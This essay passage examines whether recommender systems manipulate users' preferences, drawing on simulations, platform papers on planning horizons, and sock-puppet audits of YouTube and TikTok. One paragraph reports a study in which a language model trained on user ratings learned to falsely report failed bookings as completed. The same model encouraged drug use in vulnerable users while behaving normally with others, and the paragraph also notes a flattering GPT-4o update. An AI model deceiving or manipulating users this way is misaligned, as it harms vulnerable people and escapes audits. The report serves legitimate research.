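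If the model predicts a 60% chance of a click and the user clicks 62% of the time, retraining raises the prediction to 62%. By then the user clicks 64% of the time, so the next round raises it again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under their assumptions this process has no stable point. The earlier result that retraining can settle at a stable point doesn't apply, because many matrix-factorization systems don't meet its conditions. In simulations, the model was trained only to correct its errors in predicting the current click, yet predicted click probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on items similar to the user's apparent favourites at the start.

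The same paper reports an experiment on Facebook, where three of its authors worked. It involved people who had been shown borderline nudity in more than 25% of their videos over a week. The experimenters cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these people and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, while the group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

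If the recommender had been steering these people towards borderline videos because that raised engagement, removing the videos should have lowered engagement. The result looks more like a feedback loop that had gone further than people wanted. This evidence isn't decisive, because three weeks is short and the recommender may have been optimizing something other than likes and comments, such as watch time. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

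*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found in a simulation that the feedback loop amplified an existing bias towards popular items and made the profiles of different groups of users more alike. The amplification was stronger for women, who were a minority in the data.

Newer simulations start from real purchase and listening histories and retrain the recommender as they go. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported that the feedback loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied while concentrating total sales on fewer products. Four months later, they revised the finding about individuals in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which followed simulated Amazon customers and listeners on the music service Last.fm for two years, with eight different recommenders. Users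 who followed more recommendations often ended up with more varied consumption than users who followed fewer, especially on Last.fm. But each user's consumption became less varied over time, however many recommendations they followed.

It also fell when users followed no recommendations at all. The simulated users mostly choose popular items and items they have chosen before, and those habits alone apparently narrowed their consumption. An auditor who tracked only the heavy users of recommendations would have seen steady narrowing and might well have blamed the recommender. Both papers measure what people consume, so neither can show whether tastes narrowed too.

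### Wary users and vulnerable ones

Most of these simulations assume that users do nothing to resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice when their opinions have moved too far from where they started, and who then click less. Each time the gap exceeds a set tolerance, the user's probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor. If the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from the user's original view, that probability falls to zero, and the recommendations no longer influence the user directly. A platform that depends on clicks would lose by pushing such users hard. But the recommender in the paper's main analysis always shows the same thing, which leaves open whether one that planned ahead would learn to move users slowly enough to stay within their tolerance.

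Some users may be much easier to influence than others, and experiments with chatbots suggest that training can teach a model to target them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage habits such as drug use in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them from cues in their messages and behaved normally with everyone else, so an audit that reported averages could easily miss the problem. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, but they started from a commercial model with safety training,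 and the conversations resembled real uses of chatbots. A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on such ratings may have contributed. These cases make it more plausible that training on user approval can produce manipulation that nobody designed. They are weaker evidence about lasting changes in what people want, since the experimental conversations were only one or two turns long.

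### What an observer would see

In most of these simulations, the feeds produced by planning and myopic recommenders differ mainly in how far or how fast the feeds shift. In the one exception, planning produces a distinctive sequence of content, but this result depends on the assumption that opposing content polarizes people, which field experiments only partly support.

| Simulation | In the feed | In the user |
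|---|---|---|
| Attractor points, long horizon | Strong drift away from starting interests, towards the same region for everyone | Preferences gather in that region and choices become more predictable |
| Attractor points, myopic | Weaker drift in the same direction | A smaller shift in the same direction |
| Opposing content polarizes, long horizon | For partisans, a trial period, then opposing content, then like-minded content | Partisans become keener on their own side, while centrists don't change |
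| Interest grows with clicks, myopic | Narrowing to a few items | Growing interest in those items |
| Interest grows with clicks, long horizon | Faster narrowing, to the items whose appeal changes most quickly | Faster and larger changes in interest |
| Routine retraining of a click predictor | Concentration on items like the early favourites | Likes and dislikes both harden |
| Users who click less when their opinions drift | Possibly no change, but fewer clicks | Opinions stay closer to where they began |

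## Checking whether deployed recommenders plan far enough ahead

Defenders of the manipulation theory can say that audits found weak drift because YouTube and TikTok were running myopic recommenders, which are not rewarded for steering their users. Outsiders can partly check this, because engineers at several large platforms have published papers on how their recommenders work.

This reply means conceding that, if the platforms' recommenders were myopic when audited and nothing else in the system planned ahead, Russell was wrong to say that the algorithms had already learnt to manipulate people. His argument would then stand only as a warning about recommenders with longer horizons.

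### What to look for in a platform's paper

Whether a recommender plans ahead depends more on its reward than on the name of its method. A company can use reinforcement learning but reward the system only for the user's response to the current video, in which case the system plans no further ahead than a click predictor.

How far ahead a recommender plans depends on the length of a step as well as the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.95, a steady reward at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 times a single step's reward, so the system plans roughly 20 steps ahead. That is perhaps ten minutes if a step is one short video, but five days if a step is a visit to the app and the user opens it four times a day. Engineers may also stop adding up reward after a fixed time, in which case later rewards don't count, whatever γ is.

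The system's state is the information it has about the user when it chooses a recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a state that counts a user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. Those counts would show a growing taste for fasting videos. Methods such as Q-learning estimate future reward from the next state, so they can't credit a recommendation for a change in taste that the state doesn't record.

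*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning platform, built by Facebook's engineers, that tests whether any feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and helps predict reward. If no feature does, planning ahead gains nothing and a bandit algorithm would do as well. A company could run the same check on features that track its users' interests, but outsiders don't have the data.

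It also matters whether the system learns from its own recommendations or from logs of what older recommenders did. Logs may contain very few of the long sequences of recommendations needed to steer users' preferences, whereas a system that learns from its own results can try slightly unusual recommendations and build on the ones that increase engagement.

### YouTube, Facebook and X

Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic but increasingly designed for long-term engagement. YouTube was in the middle of this change in 2018 and 2019.

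*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that YouTube was already using. It chose from millions of videos using a state that summarized the user's history. Its reward reflected activity such as clicks and watch time, which the engineers added up over 4–10 hours. The system could therefore be rewarded for getting someone absorbed in a subject for an evening, but not for a taste that took a month to develop.

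The engineers trained the system mostly on logs from earlier recommenders, reweighting the data to correct for which videos those recommenders tended to show. To keep the estimates stable, they corrected only for the current recommendation and ignored differences in what the new system would recommend afterwards. The credit a video received for viewing over the next few hours therefore reflected what people watched under the older recommenders. This makes it hard for the system to learn a plan with several coordinated steps, like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, although repeated retraining could produce one gradually.

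The nominator, which had a horizon of hours, was also only one of many systems nominating videos, and a separate ranking model decided what appeared on the page. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, state that the existing YouTube ranker was myopic and scored videos by their predicted immediate engagement, so it had almost no horizon.

Ie and colleagues then tested a longer horizon in the ranker itself, using a method called SlateQ. For three weeks, a small share of users got homepage recommendations scored by predicted engagement over up to *N* days. The test ranker used the same network structure and inputs as the production ranker, so the experiment came unusually close to isolating the effect of the horizon. Engagement rose significantly, but the paper does not report a launch.

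It also leaves the horizon uncertain. The test discounted reward by the time between visits, multiplying the value of a visit at time t₂, as seen from time t₁, by

γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

where c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c one day, watch time a week later would count for about 48% of its value. With the same γ and c at one hour, it would count for practically nothing. The paper gives no values of γ, c or *N* for the live test.

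A longer horizon can raise engagement by improving the quality of recommendations, so higher engagement isn't evidence of steering either. In the paper's own simulation, the long-horizon methods learned to recommend much higher-quality documents than the myopic ones, which made sessions longer. YouTube's gain may have had the same cause, and the experiment did not measure what users wanted before and after.

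The Facebook system in the *Horizon* paper made a narrower choice, whether to send someone a notification or drop it. Its reward rose with the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and fell with each notification sent. Facebook used it in place of an earlier click-predicting system for some notifications. In a live test, it initially performed as well as the old system, then did better as it retrained each day on data it had generated. For notifications to people who run Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks, but the paper gives no discount factor.

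Flodorner, commenting on zdgroff's post, took the choice of a Q-learning method as a sign of at least some short-term planning, but noted that a myopic bandit might have done equally well. The system could perhaps learn to get users into the habit of opening Facebook, but it could influence which kinds of posts they preferred only indirectly, by choosing which notifications to let through.

X, then called Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023. The main ranking model predicted the probability of responses such as a like, a reply or a repost, and the system added up these probabilities using fixed weights. None of the terms covered a return visit on a later day. According to the notes published with the code, staff had adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's overall metrics. The scoring was therefore myopic, but the weights may have reflected longer-term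 effects.

### A long horizon with eight dials

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has fully launched a recommender with a much longer horizon. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe training it to shorten the time before users come back. Its discount factor is 0.95 per visit, with no discounting within a visit, so its horizon is roughly 20 visits, as in the example above.

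However, the system influences which videos are shown only by weighting other models' predictions. Those models predict eight responses to each candidate video, including watch time, likes, follows and comments, and for every request the system sets each prediction's weight between 0 and 4. It might learn that favouring videos people comment on brings them back sooner, but it can't single out a topic to promote, such as extreme fasting. Its state covers the user's last three requests, along with a profile and summary statistics, so it would capture a slow change of taste only roughly.

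Cai and colleagues also compared planning horizons in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. Simulated users took an average of 2.001 days to return to a basic version of the recommender with γ at 0, and 1.961 days with γ at 0.9. This 2% improvement suggests that planning ahead helps, but not by much when the recommender can adjust only these settings. The comparison measured return times but not users' preferences.

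### Generative recommenders since 2025

Newer recommenders are based on the design of language models. They generate the identifiers of items to show, much as a chatbot generates words, and companies often refine them with reinforcement learning. The rewards are mostly immediate, although the use of reinforcement learning resembles the setting Russell worried about.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that handled about 25% of requests on Kuaishou's main apps. A second model predicts whether the user will click, like, watch at length or respond in other ways to each video the system recommends, and combines these predictions into a personalized score that serves as the reward. The input can include up to 100,000 videos from the user's past, but the reward covers only the predicted response to the video being scored.

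*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender trained on real user responses instead of predicted ones. A video counts as a success if the user plays it for unusually long compared with videos of similar length in their history, and as a failure if they mark it as disliked. The system learns partly from responses to its own recommendations, so it has the live feedback that the logs lacked. However, it is still not rewarded for what the user does on later days.

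*OneMall* (2026) describes Kuaishou's shopping recommender, which likewise takes its reward from the live ranking model's predictions of clicks and purchases. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue that OneRec's training aligns it with such a model and does not optimize long-term reward. Their own method plans over a whole music session, but they tested it only on stored data.

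Companies that want users to return often look for something they can measure sooner. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest did this. The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded use on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% made that change. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth were among the best predictors. Pinterest now rewards recommendations for actions such as saves and downloads up to the end of the session, and uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications.

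*GenRec* (2026) describes a similar approach at Netflix, where training gives more weight to the kinds of engagement that have been associated with members returning or exploring more of the catalogue. Netflix's engineers preferred this to full reinforcement learning because it is easier to deploy and maintain.

This practice makes it harder to tell a myopic recommender from a far-sighted one. Pinterest's reward stops at the end of the session, but its designers chose it because it predicts a change in users' habits weeks later. That prediction is based on correlation, and keen users may both save more and return more without either causing the other. Live tests did show gains in retention, so the signal had some value. Still, a recommender trained this way is rewarded for changing a user's tastes only if the change increases saves and downloads in that session.

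*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) tries to credit recommendations at a streaming service for events days later. A language model reads a user's history and labels the later events that a recommendation helps to explain, and the reward is the number of those events. A recommender trained this way would optimize over a long horizon and directly choose what to show, but so far its engineers have evaluated the method only by replaying past recommendations.

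| Described by | What the system chooses | How far ahead reward counts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Candidate videos on YouTube | 4–10 hours | Production |
| Ie and colleagues | Ranking on YouTube's homepage | Up to an undisclosed number of days | Three-week live test |
| Gauci and colleagues | Whether Facebook sends a notification | Undisclosed | Production |
| Cai and colleagues | Eight ranking weights on Kuaishou | About 20 visits | Production |
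| *OneRec Technical Report* | Videos on Kuaishou | The current video | Production |
| Wang and colleagues | Items on Pinterest | The end of the session | Production |
| Matveev and colleagues | Songs | About 10 songs, within a session | Offline prototype |
| *Beyond Temporal Proximity* | Items on a streaming service | Days | Offline prototype |

### A/B tests as an outer loop

A company that runs only myopic recommenders usually chooses which one to keep with an A/B test. Like population-based training, these tests can reintroduce foresight by favouring a version that changes people's tastes, if the change raises engagement before the test ends.

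How much foresight a test selects for depends on how long it runs. Suppose version A raises engagement by 0.2% from the first day without changing users' tastes, while version B slowly changes their tastes, raising engagement by another 0.01% each day. Over one week, B's average gain is only 0.04%, so A wins easily. B's daily gain reaches 1% by day 100, five times A's, but its average gain is higher only if the test runs for at least 40 days.

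Published tests are often much shorter. Kuaishou judged OneRec-V2 on one week of results from 5% of traffic, in which time spent in the main app rose by 0.467% and a measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.069%. *Coarse-to-Fine Long-term Interest Modeling for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test with about 12 million users in each group, which found a 0.056% increase in total time in the app. With that many users, companies can detect tiny effects. But any gain from slowly changing users' tastes has to compete with gains from every other improvement, and better predictions increase engagement from the first day.

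Reshuffling users between tests weakens the selection further, because it spreads people whose tastes an earlier version changed evenly across both groups, so neither new version gains an advantage from the change. But small gains can still accumulate over many tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that at YouTube each improved version became the baseline for the next test. Years of such tests could add up to considerable selection, most of it probably for better prediction.

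Engineers can also select the planning horizon. Cai and colleagues kept the discount factor γ at 0.95 because it performed better on Kuaishou than the other values they tried. Through this kind of selection, a company can end up with a recommender that benefits from changing users, even if nobody wants users to change.

Longer tests can show more of the effect of planning ahead, but their results are hard to interpret. Kuaishou followed its retention system for more than 100 days. The gains grew slowly until day 80, then rose sharply, and people ended up opening the app 0.45% more often than the comparison group. A one-week test would have missed most of this. The growth might mean that the users were changing, or only that the system was still learning.

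### Measuring what users have learned

*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes how Google separated these explanations in search advertising. Google showed groups of users different advertisements for a period, then showed all the groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from the users. Those who had seen poor advertisements had become less inclined to click on any advertisements, which the researchers called ads blindness, while good advertisements had the opposite effect.

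Comparing people's choices when they all see the same things comes close to measuring preference in the way this subject requires. But here, people's expectations about whether advertisements are worth clicking probably changed more than their tastes for particular products. The study is good evidence that what a system shows people can change their later behaviour and that a company can measure the change. It provides little evidence about whether recommendations change political views.

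The researchers also built a model that predicts these long-run effects from short-run measurements, and Google acted on the result by halving the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages. Google had favoured immediate revenue but now considered how users would change, and the advertising system itself didn't need to plan ahead. In this case, Google had an incentive to show fewer and better advertisements. An outer loop that adjusts a system for long-run results selects whatever keeps people responsive, which may be manipulation but may equally be treating them well.

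### YouTube and TikTok at the time of the audits

By the middle of 2019, YouTube's production nominator had a horizon of hours, its homepage ranker was myopic, and the company had successfully tested a ranker that looked further ahead. Neither YouTube paper covers what the company did next. Haroon and colleagues published their audit in 2022, by which time YouTube could have launched or abandoned the longer-horizon ranker. Explaining that audit's results by a short horizon therefore means extrapolating from a system at least two years older.

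The case for TikTok is even weaker because none of these papers describes its ranker. Kuaishou offers a similar product, but it has used both a retention system that looks about 20 visits ahead and a video generator that considers only the current video. TikTok could use either approach or both. The papers on YouTube also don't report how long its longest experiments ran or how much weight return visits carried in launch decisions, so the outer loop is as uncertain as the ranker.

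The short-horizon reply is therefore plausible but unproven for the feeds that auditors recorded. It fits the production systems in these papers fairly well, since none of those systems both plans weeks ahead and directly controls which videos people see. YouTube could settle much of the question for its own feed by publishing the values of *N*, c and γ from the 2019 test and the date it launched that ranker, if it did.

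## Reading a sock-puppet audit of YouTube or TikTok

Outsiders can record what a platform recommends, but they can't see how far ahead its recommender optimizes. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers first seed each account with a history, usually by having it search for a topic and watch some of the results. The account then follows a fixed rule, such as playing whatever comes up next, or watching every video about vaccines and skipping the rest. The researchers label the recommended videos by topic or political slant and measure how the mix changes.

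An audit's result depends on choices at every step, as Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand argue in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*. One is which part of the site to record. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a YouTube audit run from computers in Kyrgyzstan, recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately, because a platform may personalize one of these heavily and another hardly at all. Researchers also choose between the website and the phone app, and between logged-in accounts and fresh browsers. They must also decide how an account treats videos outside its topic, which can determine the result.

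### A hundred thousand puppets on YouTube

The largest of these audits, by Haroon and colleagues, is now mostly of historical interest because it describes YouTube as it was by early 2022, when the preprint came out. The journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), has milder conclusions than the preprint. Both versions report the same total of 15,323,930 videos, so the differences probably come from relabelling and reanalysis.

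To label a video, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video's slant runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If the people sharing a video follow 80 right-wing accounts and 20 left-wing ones, its slant is 0.6, where the "very right" category begins. The scale measures a video's audience, so a moderate video that mostly conservatives share will count as right-wing.

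After training on 100 videos of one political leaning, the puppets got homepages that clearly reflected it. In the journal version, the first recommendation was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Over the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. YouTube seems to have inferred a political leaning and not just a favourite channel. For puppets trained only on Fox News, just 21 of 176 homepage recommendations came from Fox News.

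Each puppet then started from a seed video and followed YouTube's up-next recommendations for 20 steps. At each step, Haroon and colleagues measured exposure to a leaning as its share of the videos divided by its share of the seed videos. In the preprint, the seeds were split evenly among five leanings, so each leaning started at 20%. By the twentieth step, exposure to like-minded videos was 1.32 for left puppets and 1.37 for right puppets, or about 26% and 27% of the videos they watched.

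The journal version reports no sustained increase for very-left puppets. For very-right ones, exposure was 1.7 at the first recommendation and 1.3 at the twentieth. The researchers describe this as an increase deeper in the trail, and they think the overall pattern points to more exposure. But they are comparing against the seed video, which they chose themselves. From YouTube's first recommendation onward, the share of very-right videos fell. The figures mainly show that YouTube personalized recommendations using the puppet's history straight away, whatever video it started from, which is poor evidence of a gradual pull.

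The researchers also checked whether like-minded videos became more extreme along the trail. In the preprint, the mean slant of these videos went from 0.78 to 0.83 for right puppets and from −0.80 to −0.86 for left ones, which the researchers called radicalization. In the journal version, it went from 0.77 to 0.79 and from −0.75 to −0.79, and they said they found no meaningful increase in extremity. The change of 0.02 for right puppets is tiny, equivalent to swapping one left-wing account for a right-wing one when the people sharing a video follow 100 of the listed accounts. The averages leave out every video outside the puppet's own category, so they can't show whether the trail as a whole was moving towards the extreme or the centre.

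A third measure used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classified as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. The lists are broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Haroon and colleagues suspect the decline reflects gaps in the lists, which covered 37.9% of the channels at the first step but only 21.6% at the twentieth.

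They also report that 36.1% of puppets came across at least one such channel. An account with a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps has a 33% chance of coming across at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰), so we would expect a figure of about a third with hardly any drift. The rise from 1.2% to 2.5% is better evidence of drift, and it is small.

Even the political direction of the drift is uncertain. The journal version reports a right-wing bias, partly because 44% of centrist puppets' first homepage recommendations were right or very right. In the preprint, centrist puppets following up-next recommendations saw more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) describes another audit from the same year, which found that YouTube generally led accounts towards the centre, and away from far-right content faster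 than from far-left content. None of these results shows the typical account ending up at an extreme.

### Cooking and climate change on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website from US internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account had one of four topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and usually a side to take on it. Most accounts watched 25 matching videos from TikTok's search results, waited a day, then scrolled the For You feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days.

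A language model, GPT-4.1, selected the account's response to each video based on the video's description and transcript. If the video matched the account's topic and side, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Nearly all the accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as the neutral comparison. The accounts skipped everything else after a second or two. The model's topic labels matched the researchers' on 95–98% of test videos, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

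The audit tracked three kinds of drift. Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match any of the account's interests, including cooking. Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between the contested topic and cooking, and polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of that topic.

During seeding, half of the first 64 accounts had watched cooking videos as well as videos on their assigned topic. The share of matching videos in their feeds quickly rose to around 70%, and almost all of these were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the contested topic, but this made little difference.

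The other 32 accounts had watched only the contested topic during seeding. Over 15 days, each group of eight received this many videos on its topic:

| Topic | Videos on the topic | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Mostly unrelated videos at first, then mostly cooking |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few vaccine videos early on, with cooking passing half only near the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | A growing number at first, with cooking ahead after five days |
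| US politics | 5,117 | Politics and cooking together soon made up most of the feed, and their shares stayed stable |

The accounts' script caused some of the shift from conspiracy theories to recipes, so the shift alone doesn't show that TikTok steers people that way. The script made the accounts like cooking videos as readily as videos on their assigned topic. Suppose an ordinary feed contained 30 cooking videos and one climate video per thousand. An account that responded identically to both would send 30 signals of interest in cooking for every one in climate change. A recommender that only followed these signals would add more cooking videos, get more likes for them, and soon recommend little else.

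Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains everything, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses, about 20–30 million, yet TikTok treated the two topics very differently. This point is fair but not strong, because hashtag totals don't show how many new videos were available to US accounts in September 2025, or how well those videos held viewers.

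An earlier TikTok audit suggests that one interest can crowd out another even when neither is controversial. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots in the summer of 2024, most of which watched around 3,000 videos over about a week. Some responded only to gaming videos, some only to food, and some to both. When a video matched a bot's interests, the bot rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. Bots with both interests were scripted to treat gaming and food equally, but a model fitted to their feeds estimated a long-run mix of 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% neither.

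TikTok personalized quickly in this audit. It noticeably increased the share of videos matching a bot's interests after an average of 66 videos for gaming bots and 140 for food bots. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos and 52% of the food bots' videos matched. The researchers also wanted to run bots with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok kept removing those bots, so they had to compare each bot's videos with its own first videos and with those shown to bots that had other interests.

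US politics was the only topic in the 2025–26 audit with enough videos for a good test of drift between the two sides. Accounts that took a side, left or right, mostly got videos from that side and occasionally from the other, and the balance didn't drift. TikTok identified each account's side early and kept serving videos from that side.

Pecher and colleagues then ran four more accounts that responded equally to both sides. On a scale where −1 means only videos opposing right-wing politics and +1 means only videos supporting it, these accounts' feeds started around −0.7 and ended around −0.8. If the scale is a simple difference in shares, the share of opposing videos rose from about 85% to 90%. With four accounts over nine days, this change could easily reflect events in the US at the time. The researchers raise this possibility themselves and say an audit would have to run for months to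 test it.

### Browsers with no history on YouTube Shorts

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) report the clearest drift towards entertainment. They opened short videos about the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and various general subjects, and scrolled through 50 recommendations from each. In the sequences that began with political videos, relevance to the starting topic fell almost to zero at the first recommendation. Entertainment soon dominated, and views and likes per video rose sharply. They also found a shift from anger and neutrality towards joy, although their labelling model agreed with human emotion labels only 62% of the time on one test set and 72% on another.

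Every chain began in a fresh browser with no login, cookies or viewing history. YouTube therefore had only one video on which to base its recommendations, and it recommended what most people watch. An account with a year of political viewing might get quite different recommendations.

The researchers repeated the experiment with viewing times of 3 seconds, 15 seconds and up to a minute, and found that watching for longer didn't keep the chain on topic. But in each version, the browser watched every video for the same length of time, regardless of topic. A minute of naval news followed by a minute each of 20 comedy clips leaves a record that suggests a viewer who enjoys comedy. To test whether YouTube would keep recommending political videos to a viewer interested in them, the researchers would have to make the browser watch those and skip the comedy.

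A follow-up by Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared images from the videos instead of titles and transcripts. Recommendations drifted further from their starting point after South China Sea videos than after general ones. Each chain of recommendations was only ten videos long and again started in an empty browser, so the study confirms the pattern but does not explain what causes it.

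### Results that expire

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier TikTok audits, more than three and a half years after the main one. The attempt took about nine person-months. Some of the original code was incomplete or missing, TikTok's web pages had changed, and about a quarter of what the bots now encountered was advertising. One part of the original set-up was also backwards, because the bots watched a smaller share of the videos they were meant to like than of the others.

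The findings had changed too. In the main original study, the feeds of two bots behaving identically were 35% similar, judged by shared hashtags, compared with about 10% in the replication. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. They couldn't tell how much of the difference came from changes in the recommender, the available videos or their own method.

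The apparent effect of location depended heavily on how the audit measured similarity between feeds. When it used the proportion of hashtags that two videos share, feeds from other countries were mostly about ten times less similar to American feeds than American feeds were to each other. When it counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, the gap for the same feeds shrank to roughly 65% against 80–90%.

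They also asked TikTok for the data it held on their bots. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing, as they were for ordinary accounts used only through the website. Pecher and colleagues' audit also used the website, so if TikTok's recommender ignores those actions too, the audit's accounts may have sent a weaker signal than intended. A like for a climate video, for example, may have had no effect on later recommendations. The accounts also watched matching videos in full, which TikTok does record, so the audit could still test how recommendations respond to viewing.

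In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) controlled TikTok's phone app instead of using the website. They also cloned accounts by replaying an account's recorded viewing to TikTok from a new one. The recommender treated the copies like the original, so the researchers could have one copy skip a topic while another marked it "Not Interested", and attribute any difference to that choice. Both responses reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button usually reduced it more. When some copies went back to watching the topic, it often took over their feeds again, more so for cooking and fitness than for sports betting.

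This is a large improvement on comparing accounts with different histories. But a single audit covers only one version of a platform during one period, so the YouTube figures from 2022 can't be combined with the TikTok figures from 2026 to estimate how strongly recommenders in general cause drift.

### A puppet can't change its mind

A puppet's script determines its preferences. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, an account assigned to climate change liked every matching climate video on day 15 just as it had on day 1, and it would have done so whatever TikTok had shown it in between. The up-next puppets in the YouTube audit had no fixed tastes at that stage, since they played whatever came next. Such an audit can't detect a shift in preferences because none can occur. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither people's attitudes nor what real users click on. Counterfactual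 bots have the same limitation once they begin following recommendations.

Some scripts change partway through. Kaplan and colleagues use "relapse" to mean that a topic returns to an account's feed after the account starts watching it again. But they decided in advance when the account would start watching again, so the experiment shows how TikTok responds to a change in behaviour and can't show whether TikTok would have caused one.

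A feed that doesn't drift may still change people. The accounts interested in US politics had the most stable feeds in Pecher and colleagues' audit, and they received thousands of political videos, nearly all from one side. If videos do change political views, a person with that feed might have changed more than one whose feed had shifted to cooking, even though an audit would record no drift in the political feed.

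Sock puppets could still pick up traces of a policy that steers users' preferences. If a recommender had learned from real users that a certain sequence of videos shifts people's preferences, it might show a puppet the same sequence, at least until the puppet's behaviour led it to stop. The simulated recommender that showed partisans opposing content first would probably do this. An auditor would see the odd sequence but not its effect on a person. The puppet would not respond as people do, so its feed might then diverge from a real user's.

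These audits may also be too short to detect slow effects. The YouTube puppets trained for 50 minutes and then watched 20 videos. A chain of 50 Shorts lasts at most 50 minutes, and Pecher and colleagues' accounts watched for about 15 hours in total. Kuaishou's retention system has a horizon of about 20 visits, but an account that logs in once a day for 15 days makes only 15. If TikTok had a similar system and it worked slowly, a 15-day audit would end before the effect had fully developed.

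### Two readings of drift towards popular videos

The Shorts chains moved to entertainment, and cooking displaced three of the four contested topics on TikTok. One possible explanation is that the companies may moderate sensitive subjects, either by lowering their scores or by keeping them out of the pool of candidates. If so, the audits show the effects of that moderation and little about what the recommender would do without it.

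On the other reading, the recommender moves accounts towards content that satisfies people easily, such as recipes, which would fit Russell's argument. But a myopic recommender would also offer recipes to an account it had little data on, because most people watch them, so this drift isn't evidence of manipulation either.

The evidence that TikTok moderates misinformation is mixed. Pecher and colleagues note that TikTok's search often blocked queries about climate change with a notice that the topic was unavailable, which suggests that TikTok moderated that topic. Accounts seeded with vaccine misinformation saw an average of only two vaccine videos in 15 days, which is also consistent with moderation. But accounts set up to seek videos defending the flat-earth theory got far more relevant videos than accounts set up to seek debunking, which got about eight on average. A company suppressing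 misinformation would presumably do the reverse, unless it considered the theory harmless. TikTok also didn't keep contentious politics out of the feed.

A video on a popular subject may itself be unpopular. An account that likes cooking, for example, may get recipes that hardly anyone else has watched. Baumann and colleagues found that as feeds came to match the bots' interests, the videos in them had fewer likes. In Mosnar and colleagues' replication, average play counts also fell over time, even for the control accounts. So TikTok accounts with a history don't seem to drift towards the most popular videos. The Shorts chains did drift towards them, but they were run in browsers with no history.

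Seeding accounts with a harmless but unpopular subject, such as bookbinding, would help separate the two readings, because TikTok has no obvious reason to restrict it. If bookbinding disappeared from the feed as quickly as climate change did, moderation would not be needed to explain the climate change result. Moderation would look much more likely if bookbinding stayed in the feed while climate change disappeared, provided that similar numbers of new videos were available on both subjects.

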